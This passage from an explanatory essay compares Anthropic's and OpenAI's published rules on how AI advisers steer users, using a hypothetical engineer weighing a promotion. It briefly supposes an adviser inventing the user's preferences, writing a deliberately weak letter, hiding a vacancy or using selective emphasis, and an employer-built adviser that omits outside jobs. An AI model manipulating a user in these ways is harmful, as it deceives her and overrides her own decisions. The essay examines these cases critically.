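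In a 2018 reply, Sunstein accepts part of this. He says his standard works well if people already have a clear preference, like a driver using satellite navigation to reach a chosen address, or if they want help with self-control. It gives no single answer if people would be content with either outcome, or if the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. The last case applies to the engineer if directors come to value influence and engineers come to value technical work. An adviser that picked one of these futures and told her she "really" wanted it would be inventing a preference for her.

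### What the developers' rules leave open

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to decide matters in their own lives. OpenAI also favors restraint, arguing in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if it trained models to obey only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for a vast number of people.

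OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concern teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and clarity about what a model can and can't do. The notes list no changes to the Spec's rules on steering and respecting decisions, which the table compares with Anthropic's.

| Situation | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
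| The user's choice looks unwise | Voice concerns, then respect the choice | Push back politely, then respect the final decision |
| The user asks what to do | Speak frankly, like a knowledgeable friend, and give an opinion where relevant | Asked whether to leave a partner, help the user think and don't answer for them |
| The model knows something unwelcome | Never deceive, though it may keep opinions to itself | By default, don't withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding |
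| The model won't help fully | Say so openly, with or without reasons | Be open about what it is and isn't doing |
| The user relies on the model | Accept reliance the person would endorse on reflection | Help the user manage independently and stay connected to other people |

Anthropic and OpenAI would both forbid a model to write the engineer a deliberately weak letter or hide the vacancy from her. OpenAI also explicitly forbids a model to use selective emphasis to pursue its own agenda. But if she asks "Should I apply?", a model that follows Anthropic's rules could say that it wouldn't apply in her place, while one that follows OpenAI's would probably ask what she hopes to gain.

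If she asks only for a letter, neither set of rules makes clear whether the adviser should volunteer its forecast. A prediction that she will be 0.2 points less satisfied, with a one in three chance of being wrong about the direction, might or might not "materially" change her understanding. The August update could be a reason to speak up, since "the post will make me happy" is arguably an unsupported premise. But neither company says how accurate a forecast has to be before a model should raise it.

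Reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" is hard to identify in advance. Someone who has let a chatbot choose her jobs for ten years may approve of the arrangement because she has forgotten how to choose without it. Askell and Carlsmith give an easy example, a user who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming, and a harder one, a user who relies on Claude for emotional support. In the harder case, they want Claude to give the support and also show that it cares about the person having other sources of it. They don't say whether the person's judgement before or after years of reliance should count. "Long-term flourishing" has no precise definition either, so the rules don't settle whether a model should favour satisfaction, achievement or time with friends.

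Businesses that build on these models create another gap. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company, and gives the example of telling a user who is short of money that the free plan may be enough. But a business can instruct the model to promote its own products and not mention competitors'. An employer could apparently likewise build a careers adviser that never mentions vacancies elsewhere. The model is not allowed to apply such an instruction in a way that misleads the user, unless the employer has marked the instruction as confidential.

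The engineer's seven-day delay on resignation letters could also fail under OpenAI's rules, because a user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier conflicting one. If she wrote "Send it now" on Thursday, that would cancel her Sunday request. A developer could build the delay into the product so that her message couldn't cancel it, but then the company would decide how she could cancel it.
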